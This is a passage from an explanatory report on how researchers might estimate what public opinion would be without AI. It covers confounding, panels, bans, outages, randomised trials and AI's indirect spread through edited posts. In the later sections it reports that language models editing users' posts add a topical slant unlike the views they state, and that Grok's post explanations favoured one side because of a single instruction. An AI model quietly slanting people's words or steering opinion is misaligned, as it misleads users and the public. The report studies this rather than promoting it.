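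A boycott like this can widen the gap between users and everyone else without changing anybody's mind. Among 100 people from the invented population, 50 are users, of whom 35 agree with the statement and 15 disagree. If 5 of those who disagree give up AI over a political dispute, agreement among the remaining users rises from 70% to 78%. Agreement among the low-exposure people, who now number 55, falls from 44% to 40%. The gap grows from 26 points to 38, while agreement across all 100 people stays at 57%.

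Causation can also run in both directions. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who felt less socially connected later used social chatbots more. Increased chatbot use also predicted increased loneliness on a separate, single-question measure of emotional isolation.

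No survey can show that confounding is absent. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) makes the general point that data alone can't refute an assumption of zero bias from omitted variables. But it is a warning sign if the estimated effect of AI keeps shrinking as a researcher adds traits to the model, because the traits still missing would probably shrink it further.

### Adjusting for traits that AI has changed

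One remedy is to adjust for more traits, such as trust, news habits and party, but adjusting for a trait that AI use has already changed hides part of the effect of that use. Bartels raised a similar worry about party.

News habits are one such trait. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, analysed web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024 and found that adopting ChatGPT reduced the time households spent on sites it can replace, including search and news.

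Using AI can also change how people report their political orientation. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave 1,041 British adults three short work tasks, such as improving an email, and encouraged a random half of them to use ChatGPT. That half afterwards placed themselves further to the left and expressed more support for government-provided training. Haslberger and colleagues think it unlikely that the tasks changed anyone's basic ideology, and suggest that people who had just endorsed left-wing policies may have described themselves to match. Even so, a researcher who adjusted for self-reported orientation would be adjusting for something AI use had altered.

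In the invented population, direct use adds 10 points among users. Suppose 4 of those points arise because AI makes users trust experts more. A model that holds trust constant would find an effect of 6 points, even if it had no other faults, and would put opinion without direct use at 54% instead of 52%.

Adjusting for trust can also create a difference where there was none. If AI use raises trust, a user with moderate trust today may have started with low trust, while a low-exposure person with moderate trust has probably had it all along. Matching the two on current trust can therefore compare people who started with different levels of trust.

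Traits are safer to adjust for if they were recorded before a person used AI or if AI can't change them, as with year of birth. A developer without earlier records can fit the model with and without party affiliation and publish both results, though the true value may not lie between them.

*Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) offers a more formal test for cases where the recorded traits are correlated with unrecorded ones. One of its examples concerns support for cutting spending on the poor. Under the strictest version of the test, omitted variables only about 3% as important as the recorded ones could overturn the conclusion. That figure rose to 54% in a version that also limited the omitted variables' effect on opinion. How fragile the conclusion looks therefore depends heavily on which limit a reader finds believable.

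### Young graduates and other people without a counterpart

Overlap fails when almost everyone in some group uses AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents are graduates under 30, and only 3 of those 100 have low exposure. Among low-exposure people, agreement is 37% for older people without degrees, 47% for younger people without degrees and 60% for older graduates. A simple model adds 10 points for youth and 23 for a degree, so it predicts 70% for young graduates.

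Three people are too few to test that prediction. The effects of youth and education may not simply add together, and the true figure could be 50%. A 20-point error for a tenth of the population would then shift the overall estimate by 2 points, which is more than AI's likely effect on most policy questions.

*Causal Analysis of Air Pollution Mixtures* (2024) distinguishes exposures that are impossible for some people from those that are possible but missing from the sample. Young graduates who avoid AI exist, so a larger survey could find them. More interviews would not find call-centre workers with low exposure if their employer's software drafts every reply, because nobody can do that job without high exposure.

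Poor overlap is visible in the data. The signs are that some people's estimated chance of low exposure is close to zero, a few respondents have very large weights, and models that fit equally well make different predictions. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes summarizing the problem as the share of people for whom the data contain few or no similar respondents at a given exposure level. Here, that share would be about 10%.

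Researchers often respond by trimming, which means dropping people who have no counterparts in the other group. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) explains that only the people who remain can support a reliable estimate. But a developer can't leave out young graduates if the model is meant to represent the public. The developer could instead keep young graduates' actual answers, correct everyone else's, and publish the share of answers left uncorrected.

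Each trait added to the model makes users and low-exposure people more comparable on measured traits, which can reduce confounding. But it also reduces overlap, because it becomes harder to find a low-exposure person with the same combination of traits as a given user.

### What "low exposure" has to mean

A correction also requires a precise definition of the AI use whose effect it removes. Suppose half the users in the invented population ask AI for moral advice, which raises their agreement by 18 points, and half use it for coding, which raises theirs by 2. The average effect is 10 points. In a sample where 80% of users are coders, the average effect would be only 5.2 points, so a 10-point correction would be nearly twice as large as it should be. If estimates change sharply when the definition of use narrows from "ever" to "daily", or from any purpose to advice, the original category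 is probably too broad.

The low-exposure group may also include people who used AI heavily in the past. Someone who used ChatGPT daily for two years and quit in the boycott would answer "no" when asked about current use, but their opinions may still reflect those two years. A survey should therefore separate people who have never used AI from people who have stopped.

### Checks within a single survey

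Researchers can test the full correction on a question that AI could not have affected, such as which religion respondents grew up in or whether they voted in 2020. After adjustment, AI users and people with low exposure should give the same answers. If users were still 6 points more likely to have voted in 2020, the recorded traits would not capture every relevant difference between the groups. The bias on other questions might not be 6 points, because the unrecorded differences may matter more for voting than for views on taxes.

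Passing the check isn't conclusive either. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for a gap between them is about 6 points, so a survey of 1,000 could easily miss confounding as large as that in the running example. Researchers need a bigger sample or a set of such questions.

Sensitivity analysis shows how the result would change if there were confounding of a given size. In the running example, standardisation gave 49% because it attributed to AI the whole 16-point gap that education didn't explain. Unrecorded traits actually caused 6 of those points, and users are half the population, so the estimate was 3 points too low.

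| Points due to unrecorded traits | Points due to AI | No-direct-use opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 49% |
| 6 | 10 | 52% |
| 8 | 8 | 53% |
| 16 | 0 | 57% |

At 8, the corrected 49% and today's 57% are equally far from the truth. Beyond that, the correction makes the estimate less accurate.

Researchers can use the robustness value to express the same idea without choosing a number of points. This measure, which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) attributes to Cinelli and Hazlett, is the minimum share of the remaining variation in both AI use and opinion that a hidden trait would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. In the running example, the robustness value is about 15%, but a trait that explained only 6% of the remaining variation in each would reduce the effect from 16 points to the true 10.

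These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison. In the example, education explains 17% of the variation in AI use and about 5% of the remaining variation in opinion, so a hidden trait of the required strength is quite plausible. *Long Story Short* (2021) gives a real estimate that does poorly on this comparison. The robustness values for its estimate of how petrol demand responds to price were only about 1% to 2%, while a rough measure of income explained 15% of the remaining variation in price and 7% in demand. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) observes that such methods usually still require someone to judge how large a bias is plausible.

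Worst-case bounds avoid that judgment by assuming nothing about the missing answers. Without direct AI use, anywhere from none to all of the users might agree. Adding the low-exposure half's known 44% gives

lowest: 0.5 × 44% + 0.5 × 0% = 22%

highest: 0.5 × 44% + 0.5 × 100% = 72%

The range is 50 points wide because half of the counterfactual answers are missing, and a larger survey wouldn't narrow it. In a country where 80% of people used AI, the range would be 80 points wide.

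Extra assumptions narrow the range, and each can be examined. If AI use never made anyone less likely to agree, the share of users who would have agreed without it can't exceed their current 70%, so the upper bound falls to 57%. If users would also have agreed at least as often as low-exposure people with the same education, the lower bound rises to 49%. Limits taken from experiments can narrow the range further. If direct use moved users' average by no more than 1 point in either direction, opinion without direct use lies between 56.5% and 57.5%. This range depends on the experiments being a fair guide to ordinary use, but not on low-exposure people resembling users.

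### Answers from before November 2022

A researcher can use panels surveyed before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to subtract the differences that already existed. Suppose the same panel members answered the running example's question in 2021 and 2026, and only AI changed their answers.

| | Low-exposure half | People who use AI by 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40% | 56% | 16 points |
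| 2026 | 44% | 70% | 26 points |

The gap grew by 10 points, so the researcher subtracts 10 points from the users' 70%, which gives the correct overall no-direct-use figure of 52%. Unrecorded differences between the groups don't matter if their effect on opinion stayed constant. This is a much weaker requirement than having no such differences, but it can still fail. If politics had also pushed the groups 3 points further apart, the method would attribute all 13 points to AI and estimate 50.5%. A researcher who also had answers from 2018 could check whether the gap was already growing.

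Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues applied a version of this method to 334,002 people who wrote in Reddit's largest political forum (*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, 2026). They classed the commenters as liberal, neutral or conservative by the wording of their comments from June to the start of December 2021. They then compared the three months on either side of ChatGPT's launch with the same months a year earlier, and concluded that ChatGPT made liberals' comments more liberal and conservatives' more conservative.

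The published coefficients suggest that the estimated polarization may reflect regression to the mean. On a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), liberals moved only 0.0001 in the liberal direction after ChatGPT's launch, and conservatives moved 0.0003 towards the centre. Almost all of the estimated polarization comes from the comparison year, when both groups moved about 0.003 towards the centre after November. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern because the groups were defined partly by comments from that year's "before" period. Commenters who happened to sound extreme that autumn would sound more moderate afterwards, with or without ChatGPT.

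Wang and colleagues tested false launch dates and found no earlier polarization, which makes the midterm elections of 8 November 2022 a less likely cause. Classifying commenters by what they posted before September 2021 would be a better test of the main result. Wang and colleagues attribute a rightward shift three weeks after the launch to a congressional committee's referral of Donald Trump for prosecution, so political news can easily interfere with a comparison of dates. They also couldn't observe who used ChatGPT, and a comment that a chatbot wrote may not express its poster's opinion.

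Blank and colleagues measured how much each household's browsing in 2021 overlapped with what ChatGPT would later be able to do, and used this overlap to predict which households would start using ChatGPT. The overlap is an instrumental variable, something that affects AI use but has no other connection to the outcome. Households one standard deviation higher on the measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024.

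This browsing predicts AI use too weakly for the method to be safe for opinions. The method divides the difference in outcome by the difference in AI use, which is 0.025 here, so any difference in opinion that has another cause is multiplied by 40. If households with more of this browsing were half a percentage point more likely to agree with a statement for unrelated reasons, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be wrong by 20 points. The opinions of people who spent 2021 looking up information probably did differ from other people's by at least half a point.

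Even a perfect panel leaves gaps. It has no earlier answers on issues that have arisen since 2022. Anyone now aged 18 to 21 was too young for an adult survey when ChatGPT came out, so there is no baseline for some of the people most likely to use AI. People who have left the panel may have changed in ways that the remaining members haven't. And answers from 2021 already reflect some influence from older forms of AI.

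Changes in survey method can also be mistaken for an effect of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that its panel surveys were entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024, with tablets for people who had no internet at home. In 2026, it interviewed 189 people by telephone. If none of them used chatbots, they would make up about 7% of the non-users. If speaking to an interviewer instead of answering on a screen changed their answers by 10 points, the non-users' average would shift by 0.7 points, about as much as AI may have moved users on policy questions.

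### Bans, roll-outs and outages

Access to AI sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to any one person's opinions. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, which let researchers compare Italians with people in countries where it remained available. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed those of less exposed firms by about 9% during the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but brief fall in programmers' output, because Italians found ways around the block.

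None of this research measured opinions, and a survey running in Italy that spring would probably have detected little. If a tenth of Italians used ChatGPT and losing it moved their opinions by 1 point, the national average would have moved by only 0.1 points. News of the ban could also have changed what people thought about AI or regulation, whether or not they used a chatbot. *Beyond Code* (2025), another analysis of programmers, argues that a short observation period may miss the broader effects of language models. This is a bigger problem for studying opinions, which may take months to change.

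A gradual launch gives researchers more time. The petition site Change.org offered an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the comparison and checked that people there had used other AI tools to a similar extent beforehand. It measured the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it, to avoid comparing keen users with reluctant ones. If the site had also surveyed petition writers, the same comparison could have shown whether the tool changed their views as well as their wording.

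Outages last only hours, but there are many of them and they come without warning. He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, identified 21 full ChatGPT outages during American stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024, and compared trading during each with trading at the same times of day on the previous five trading days. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, also used outages and found that trading fell, by roughly 10% of average volume according to Singapore Management University. But chatbots can fail at the same time as other services. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, reports that some coincide with failures at cloud providers, though adjusting for these didn't change its finding that traders release fewer new automated trading programs during AI disruptions.

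ChatGPT outages could reveal how many survey answers come from chatbots, though an afternoon without ChatGPT won't undo opinions that formed over two years. If 58% of online respondents normally agreed with a statement but only 55% did during outages, at the same times of day and with the same mix of people, chatbots would probably be supplying some of the answers.

### Randomising access

Random assignment removes both confounding and reverse causation. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer than earlier trials to the comparison needed to estimate no-direct-use opinion. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, one group for 14 days and the other for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations,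 and participants met more people in person. Some asked family or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have put to a chatbot, so the trial captured what people do instead of using AI.

The study measured loneliness and social life, but the same design would work for moral and political opinions. It would estimate what users think after two weeks without AI, not what they would think if they had never started using it. The participants also had to be willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, and people who depend on it more heavily would presumably refuse.

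Dropout is another weakness. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey. Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method that assumes the missing answers can be predicted from the recorded ones. Without that assumption, the worst-case range for the effect on a yes-or-no opinion would be 40 percentage points wide, even though the groups were assigned at random.

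It is easier to encourage people to use AI than to get them to abstain. Researchers offer a random group a free subscription or training, and let everyone decide whether to use AI. Suppose the offer raises AI use from 20% to 45% and shifts average opinion by 0.25 points. Dividing that shift by the 25-percentage-point rise in use (0.25) gives an effect of 1 point among the people whose use the offer changed. This division can change the estimate substantially. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a trial with Alibaba's customer service staff, the estimated effects of using an AI assistant were about four times those of having access to it.

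*How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) lists the conditions for this calculation in a trial with students. The most demanding is that assignment affects the outcome only through AI use. A free subscription might violate this condition by making people feel grateful to the company. The result also applies only to compliers, the people whose behaviour the encouragement changed, as *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* (2025) explains. Committed users would have used AI anyway, so the trial can't estimate the effect on them, although their answers may need the most correction.

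Haslberger and colleagues' experiment shows the promise of this approach because it measured real policy preferences after ordinary work tasks, without instructing the chatbot to persuade anyone. It was limited to people who already had a ChatGPT account, and they answered the questions immediately after the tasks. Encouragement raised men's support for unemployment benefits by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and lowered women's by the same amount. The average concealed this difference, so a single correction for all users would have been wrong for both men and women.

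*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) used a check that opinion trials could copy. Each participant researched two randomly chosen topics, and two other topics served as controls. A change in a participant's answers on the control topics can't be due to reading about them, so it measures how much answers drift without research.

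The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points. A trial would then need about 28,000 people to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect. If everyone had answered the same question beforehand, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 10,000 would be enough.

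## Allowing for AI's indirect influence on people who do not use it

Even a perfect trial of direct AI use would leave part of AI's influence in opinion data. People who never open a chatbot still read text that AI wrote and talk to people who use it. If this changes their answers, one person's AI use has altered another person's opinion, which is called interference. Interference isn't a problem for an estimate of today's opinion, which is supposed to include every influence on the public. It is a problem for an estimate of no-direct-use opinion only if it affects users and low-exposure people differently. But to estimate no-AI opinion, researchers have to measure indirect influence and subtract it, and they can't learn its size from the low-exposure group's answers.

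### How AI reaches people who don't use it

AI text is now common on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from 5.1 million pages in a public archive that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure of 10% for English-language pages in July 2026, although it used the same archive and one of the same detectors. Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also adjusted for the detectors' mistakes, including AI text they miss, which probably explains part of the gap. Bestvater and colleagues also found signs of AI authorship in over a third of English-language pages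 published since ChatGPT came out.

Neither estimate measures how much AI text people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the sites that other sites link to least, but on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as Yahoo and the Financial Times. The least-linked sites include those of a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor. AI text on such sites is unlikely to change readers' opinions about immigration.

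People who do not use AI may still read AI-written text in the news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. A detector classed about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, and the share was higher in small local papers. Someone who avoids chatbots but reads a small-town paper may therefore read more AI-written news than a chatbot user who reads a national one. At the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. Readers can seldom tell, because a check of 200 flagged articles found that 96.5% of their authors had not disclosed any AI use.

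Figures for social media are older. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate by Sun and colleagues that AI generated about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. ChatGPT didn't exist for the first third of that period, so the share today is probably higher.

Search engines show AI text to people who never asked for it. Gottfried and colleagues report that 60% of American adults read AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* gives shares ranging from 72% of adults under 30 to 38% of those aged 65 and over. Only 23% of the older group use chatbots. Even if all of them read the summaries, 15% of older adults read summaries without using a chatbot, which is about a fifth of the older adults who don't use chatbots. That share could be as high as half. In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans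 have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 13% weren't sure how often they came across summaries.

AI's influence probably reaches the most non-users through conversation, but nobody seems to have measured this. About half of American adults use chatbots. If friendships were random, someone with five close friends would have a 97% chance of having at least one who uses them. Friends tend to be similar in age, but even in an age group where only 23% use chatbots, the chance would be 73%. People also consult AI with others present. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that involve other people, for instance when families or groups of friends use one together. Its definition of a non-user includes people who are exposed to an assistant's output without operating it.

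Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, simulated how opinions about an AI tool could spread through a class in which some students used it and the rest avoided it. The avoiders judged how good the tool was entirely from what their classmates believed. When everyone trusted each other, the avoiders settled on the correct view of the tool sooner than the users did. But a single classmate who stubbornly held a wrong view was enough to keep everyone else's opinion wavering indefinitely. Moral or political views may spread quite differently from beliefs about a tool's competence.

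### AI's words in human speech

The best evidence that AI's habits spread through a population concerns vocabulary. ChatGPT's early versions greatly overused certain words, such as "delve" and "meticulous". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for these words in 824,634 podcast episodes. They kept only unscripted conversations, in which speakers can't paste in a chatbot's text. For each word, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's launch.

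In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's launch (95% interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false launch dates from before the real one.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

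This is good evidence that people pick up words from AI, but it doesn't show that the words reach people who don't use it. Yakura and colleagues couldn't tell which podcast speakers used ChatGPT. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) can't separate direct from indirect exposure either, because it covers technology and science podcasts, chosen because their speakers were likely to have met AI language "directly or indirectly". Written text is even harder to interpret. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes have become about twice as frequent on recent web pages since 2023, but chatbots may have generated many of them.

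A change of wording also doesn't prove a change of opinion. People can use the word "delve" whether they support the death penalty or oppose it. After "delve" became known as a sign of AI writing, its use in science and technology podcasts fell to 15% below the expected level, which looks more like a change of fashion than of conviction. People may drop an embarrassing word much more readily than a belief. Opinions could also change without any change in vocabulary, so counting words can't establish that opinions have stayed the same either.

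Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have altered the use of their comparison words too, a problem that also affects opinion data. If ChatGPT had made every word equally more common, the comparison would have shown no effect.

### How a small slant in edited posts could spread

Suppose many people ask an AI to tidy up their posts, and each edit makes a post slightly more favourable to one side. Readers who never use AI would then see a public that looks more one-sided than it is, and might adjust their own views to match. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of slant and calculates how far it could shift the opinions of a whole population.

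Tsirtsis and colleagues took human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics and asked nine language models to improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts, while preserving the author's voice and meaning. A set of classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers used balanced sets of posts for and against each topic, so edits that only made every author more emphatic would largely have averaged out. They also left out edits that reversed the author's position, since few people would publish those.

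The models still added a slant. In the main test, Google's Gemma 3 moved posts on atheism towards "against" and posts on every other topic towards "in favour". Other models had broadly similar slants, though a few were too small to be statistically significant. The views a model gave when asked directly correlated only moderately (0.41) with the slant of its edits. On atheism, the models gave favourable answers but tended to make other people's posts more hostile to it. A developer therefore can't find out how a model slants its edits just by asking for its views.

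To work out what such edits could do over time, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence. In each round, everyone combines their starting opinion with the opinions they see their contacts express:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of contacts' edited opinions

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their own starting opinion. The AI changes each opinion on its way to the reader:

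edited opinion = m × true opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The neutral point ν is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m is how much of the author's opinion remains after editing. The AI therefore acts like an extra contact of everyone in the network, one that always expresses the opinion ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues call it an "invisible neighbor". Nobody in the model asks the AI for advice, so all of its influence comes through what people read.

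The one-off bias is the amount by which a single round of editing moves the average post:

one-off bias = (1 − m) × (ν − starting average)

If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the average opinion eventually moves by

long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m)]

Suppose an AI edits everyone's posts, with stubbornness 0.3, m = 0.9, a neutral point of 0.8 and a starting average of 0.4. Then

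one-off bias = 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04

long-run shift = 0.04 × 0.7 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.076

In the first round, people whose opinions average 0.40 read posts that average 0.44. They give those posts 70% of the weight, so their average opinion rises to 0.428. The AI then edits posts that start from 0.428, and the average opinion rises to 0.446, then 0.457, before settling at about 0.476. The total shift is nearly twice the one-off bias of 0.04 because each round of editing builds on the last. Whether a network amplifies a slant depends on how firmly people hold their opinions. With a stubbornness of 0.6, the long-run shift would be only 0.025, less than the one-off bias.

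The same equations show why this kind of influence is hard to detect. If the AI edits only half the posts and everybody reads a representative mix, the average still shifts by about 0.042. The shift is the same for people who use the editor and people who don't, because they read the same posts. A survey comparing the two groups would therefore find no effect.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated partial adoption on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using slants they had measured in Gemma 3's edits. A randomly chosen share of users had the AI edit everything they posted. When 60% of users adopted it, average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of the AI's slant by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

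That ratio is the largest from a range of settings, and it doesn't necessarily mean a large shift. If the one-off bias were 0.005, 8.9 times as much would still be under 0.05. In the simple formula, the ratio cannot exceed (1 − λ) ÷ λ, which is 2.3 when stubbornness (λ) is 0.3. To reach 8.9, people would have to give their own starting opinion only about a tenth of the weight. This limit doesn't strictly apply to the simulations, which used more complicated slants and a real network, but they also produced larger shifts when people were less stubborn.

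Tsirtsis and colleagues observed the slants in edits made by real models, but simulated how those slants spread from person to person. Other researchers have tested the underlying model of influence with human participants, but Tsirtsis and colleagues did not measure people's opinions before and after they read edited posts. They say this would require a large study on a real platform. Their simulated users also accept every edit, whereas real users can reject one that doesn't sound like them.

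Companies can also change an AI model's slant quickly. Tsirtsis and colleagues used 78 posts about abortion to test X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the AI model Grok adds context to a user's post. A majority of Grok's claims about pro-life posts supported the post's position, compared with 35% of its claims about pro-choice posts. The bias was no longer statistically detectable when the researchers removed one line of X's instructions, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". An estimate of indirect influence could therefore be out of date within weeks.

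### Groups of real and simulated people

An experiment with real discussions found little change in opinion. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, recruited 711 people in the United States for 80 online sessions. Participants discussed a divisive topic in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds, and could change groups between rounds. In the main experiment, in summer 2025, Huq and colleagues randomly assigned whole sessions to one of three conditions: no AI help, AI suggestions that argued firmly for the participant's own view, or AI suggestions that also acknowledged the views of others in the group. A further 20 sessions in May 2026 replaced the AI with written advice to be cooperative.

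Only 6.4% of participants across all sessions changed their stance at any point. But the suggestions that acknowledged other views changed who talked to whom. Groups became more mixed in opinion, with the correlation between members' stances falling by 0.135. The messages participants wrote themselves were also more positive than in sessions without AI. In this case, AI changed how people spoke while their opinions stayed mostly the same.

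The discussions lasted only twelve minutes, though, and people who spend months in more mixed groups may eventually change their minds. The experiment also can't isolate the effect on non-users. About a quarter of the participants who received the cooperative suggestions never sent one, but even they had seen the suggestions on their screens.

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated longer discussions with language models as the participants. They ran 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. After seven rounds, consulting a neutral chatbot had changed the average rating by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale in like-minded groups and 0.07 in mixed ones. The effect may be smaller in mixed groups because their members already hear opposing views.

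These numbers don't show how large a correction should be, because a language model may be much easier or harder to persuade than the person it imitates. Grisold and Schneider also counted changes in either direction as positive, so random variation alone would produce a figure above zero. They present their results as hypotheses. The most useful one for survey researchers is that AI's influence depends on how varied a person's contacts are, which they can ask about in a survey.

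### Why comparing users with non-users misses it

In the running example, direct use of AI has widened the gap between the two halves by 10 points. The 4 points of indirect influence are in both the users' 70% and the low-exposure half's 44%, so they cancel out when a researcher subtracts one figure from the other.

Weighting can't remove the 4 points, because it only changes how much each group counts and both groups' answers already contain them. The weighted result is therefore today's 57%. Adding AI exposure as a covariate doesn't remove them either. A model with every relevant trait would correctly predict that 60% of users would agree if they didn't use AI. Averaging this with the low-exposure half's 44% gives 52%, still 4 points above the 48% who would agree if AI had never influenced anyone. A larger sample would make the 52% estimate more precise without removing this error.

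A covariate for indirect exposure, such as reading AI search summaries, can capture influence only if it reaches some people and not others, because influence that reaches everyone leaves no unexposed group for comparison. Answers from before ChatGPT's launch would show that the low-exposure half moved from 40% to 44%, but in a real country elections and prices would also have changed people's opinions.

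Indirect influence can also distort the estimated effect of direct use if AI users and low-exposure people receive different amounts of it. Users probably have more friends who use AI. If indirect influence raised agreement by 6 points among users and 4 among low-exposure people, the gap between them would grow by 2 points, and a researcher would wrongly attribute that increase to direct use.

Randomising individuals doesn't account for AI's indirect influence on people who don't use it. Suppose a trial gives half the students in a school access to a chatbot, and they pass on what they learn to the other half. The difference in opinion between the two halves would then exclude any influence they share.

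### Two errors that partly cancel

An estimate can also come out nearly right by accident. When the survey in the running example recorded only education, standardisation gave 49%. As an estimate of no-direct-use opinion this was 3 points too low, because the model blamed AI for differences that unrecorded traits had caused. As an estimate of no-AI opinion, it is only 1 point too high:

48% + 4 points of indirect influence − 3 points of unmeasured confounding = 49%

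| What the researcher corrects | Estimate | Error against the true 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither error | 49% | 1 point too high |
| Unmeasured confounding only | 52% | 4 points too high |
| Indirect influence only | 45% | 3 points too low |
| Both | 48% | None |

Correcting either error alone makes the estimate worse. Better data on people's traits would improve the model but move the estimate from 49% to 52%, further from the truth. A close match between a corrected figure and an outside estimate of what opinion would be without AI is therefore weak evidence that the correction works.

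The errors don't always cancel. If the unrecorded traits made users 6 points less likely to agree instead of 6 points more likely, standardisation would give 55%, and the two errors would add up to 7 points. A researcher with a single survey usually can't tell which case applies.

### Designs that can detect indirect influence

To measure indirect influence, researchers need to compare people who don't use AI but are surrounded by different amounts of it. The most reliable way is to randomise the share of users across separate groups, such as schools or villages. Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because a vaccine can also protect people who don't take it.

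The researchers first assign each group a share of people who will get access to AI, then choose those people at random within the group. If indirect influence grew in proportion to the share of users, the running example would produce these results:

| Share of the group with AI | Agreement among people without AI | Agreement among people with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | – |
| 25% | 50% | 60% |
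| 50% | 52% | 62% |
| 75% | 54% | 64% |

Within each row, the 10-point difference is the effect of direct use. The rise down the middle column is the effect of indirect influence. People without AI start at 48% here, not 40%, because access is assigned at random, so they resemble the whole population. In the groups where half the people have AI, overall agreement is 57%, the same as today's opinion in the running example.

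This design needs groups whose members rarely talk to people in other groups, or influence will leak between them. It also needs real control over access, which is difficult when anyone can open a free chatbot on a phone. And it needs many groups, because people in the same group tend to have similar opinions and each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. The required sample grows by a factor of

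1 + (people surveyed per group − 1) × correlation within groups

With 100 people per group and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 3. A simple trial would need 28,000 people to detect a 1-point effect, so this trial would need about 83,000 people in 830 groups. Detecting a 4-point effect would take about 5,200 people in 52 groups. All of these people would have to lack AI access, because their answers are the ones that reveal indirect influence.

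Huq and colleagues' experiment used part of this design. They randomised whole sessions, so influence couldn't pass between conditions, but everyone in a session received the same kind of help. If only half the people in a session had received suggestions, the other half's answers could have been compared with those from sessions without AI.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would miss influence that reaches every group. People in a village where nobody uses chatbots still read AI-written news and search summaries. If all 4 points in the running example came from national media, agreement among people without AI would be 52% in every row, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that there was no indirect influence.

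Mapping people's contacts is more practical where separate groups don't exist. Researchers ask respondents whom they discuss important matters with, find out which of those contacts use AI, and compare non-users who have many AI-using contacts with those who have few. Surveying the contacts themselves is better than relying on respondents' guesses, because students' guesses about their peers' AI use were far higher than those peers reported.

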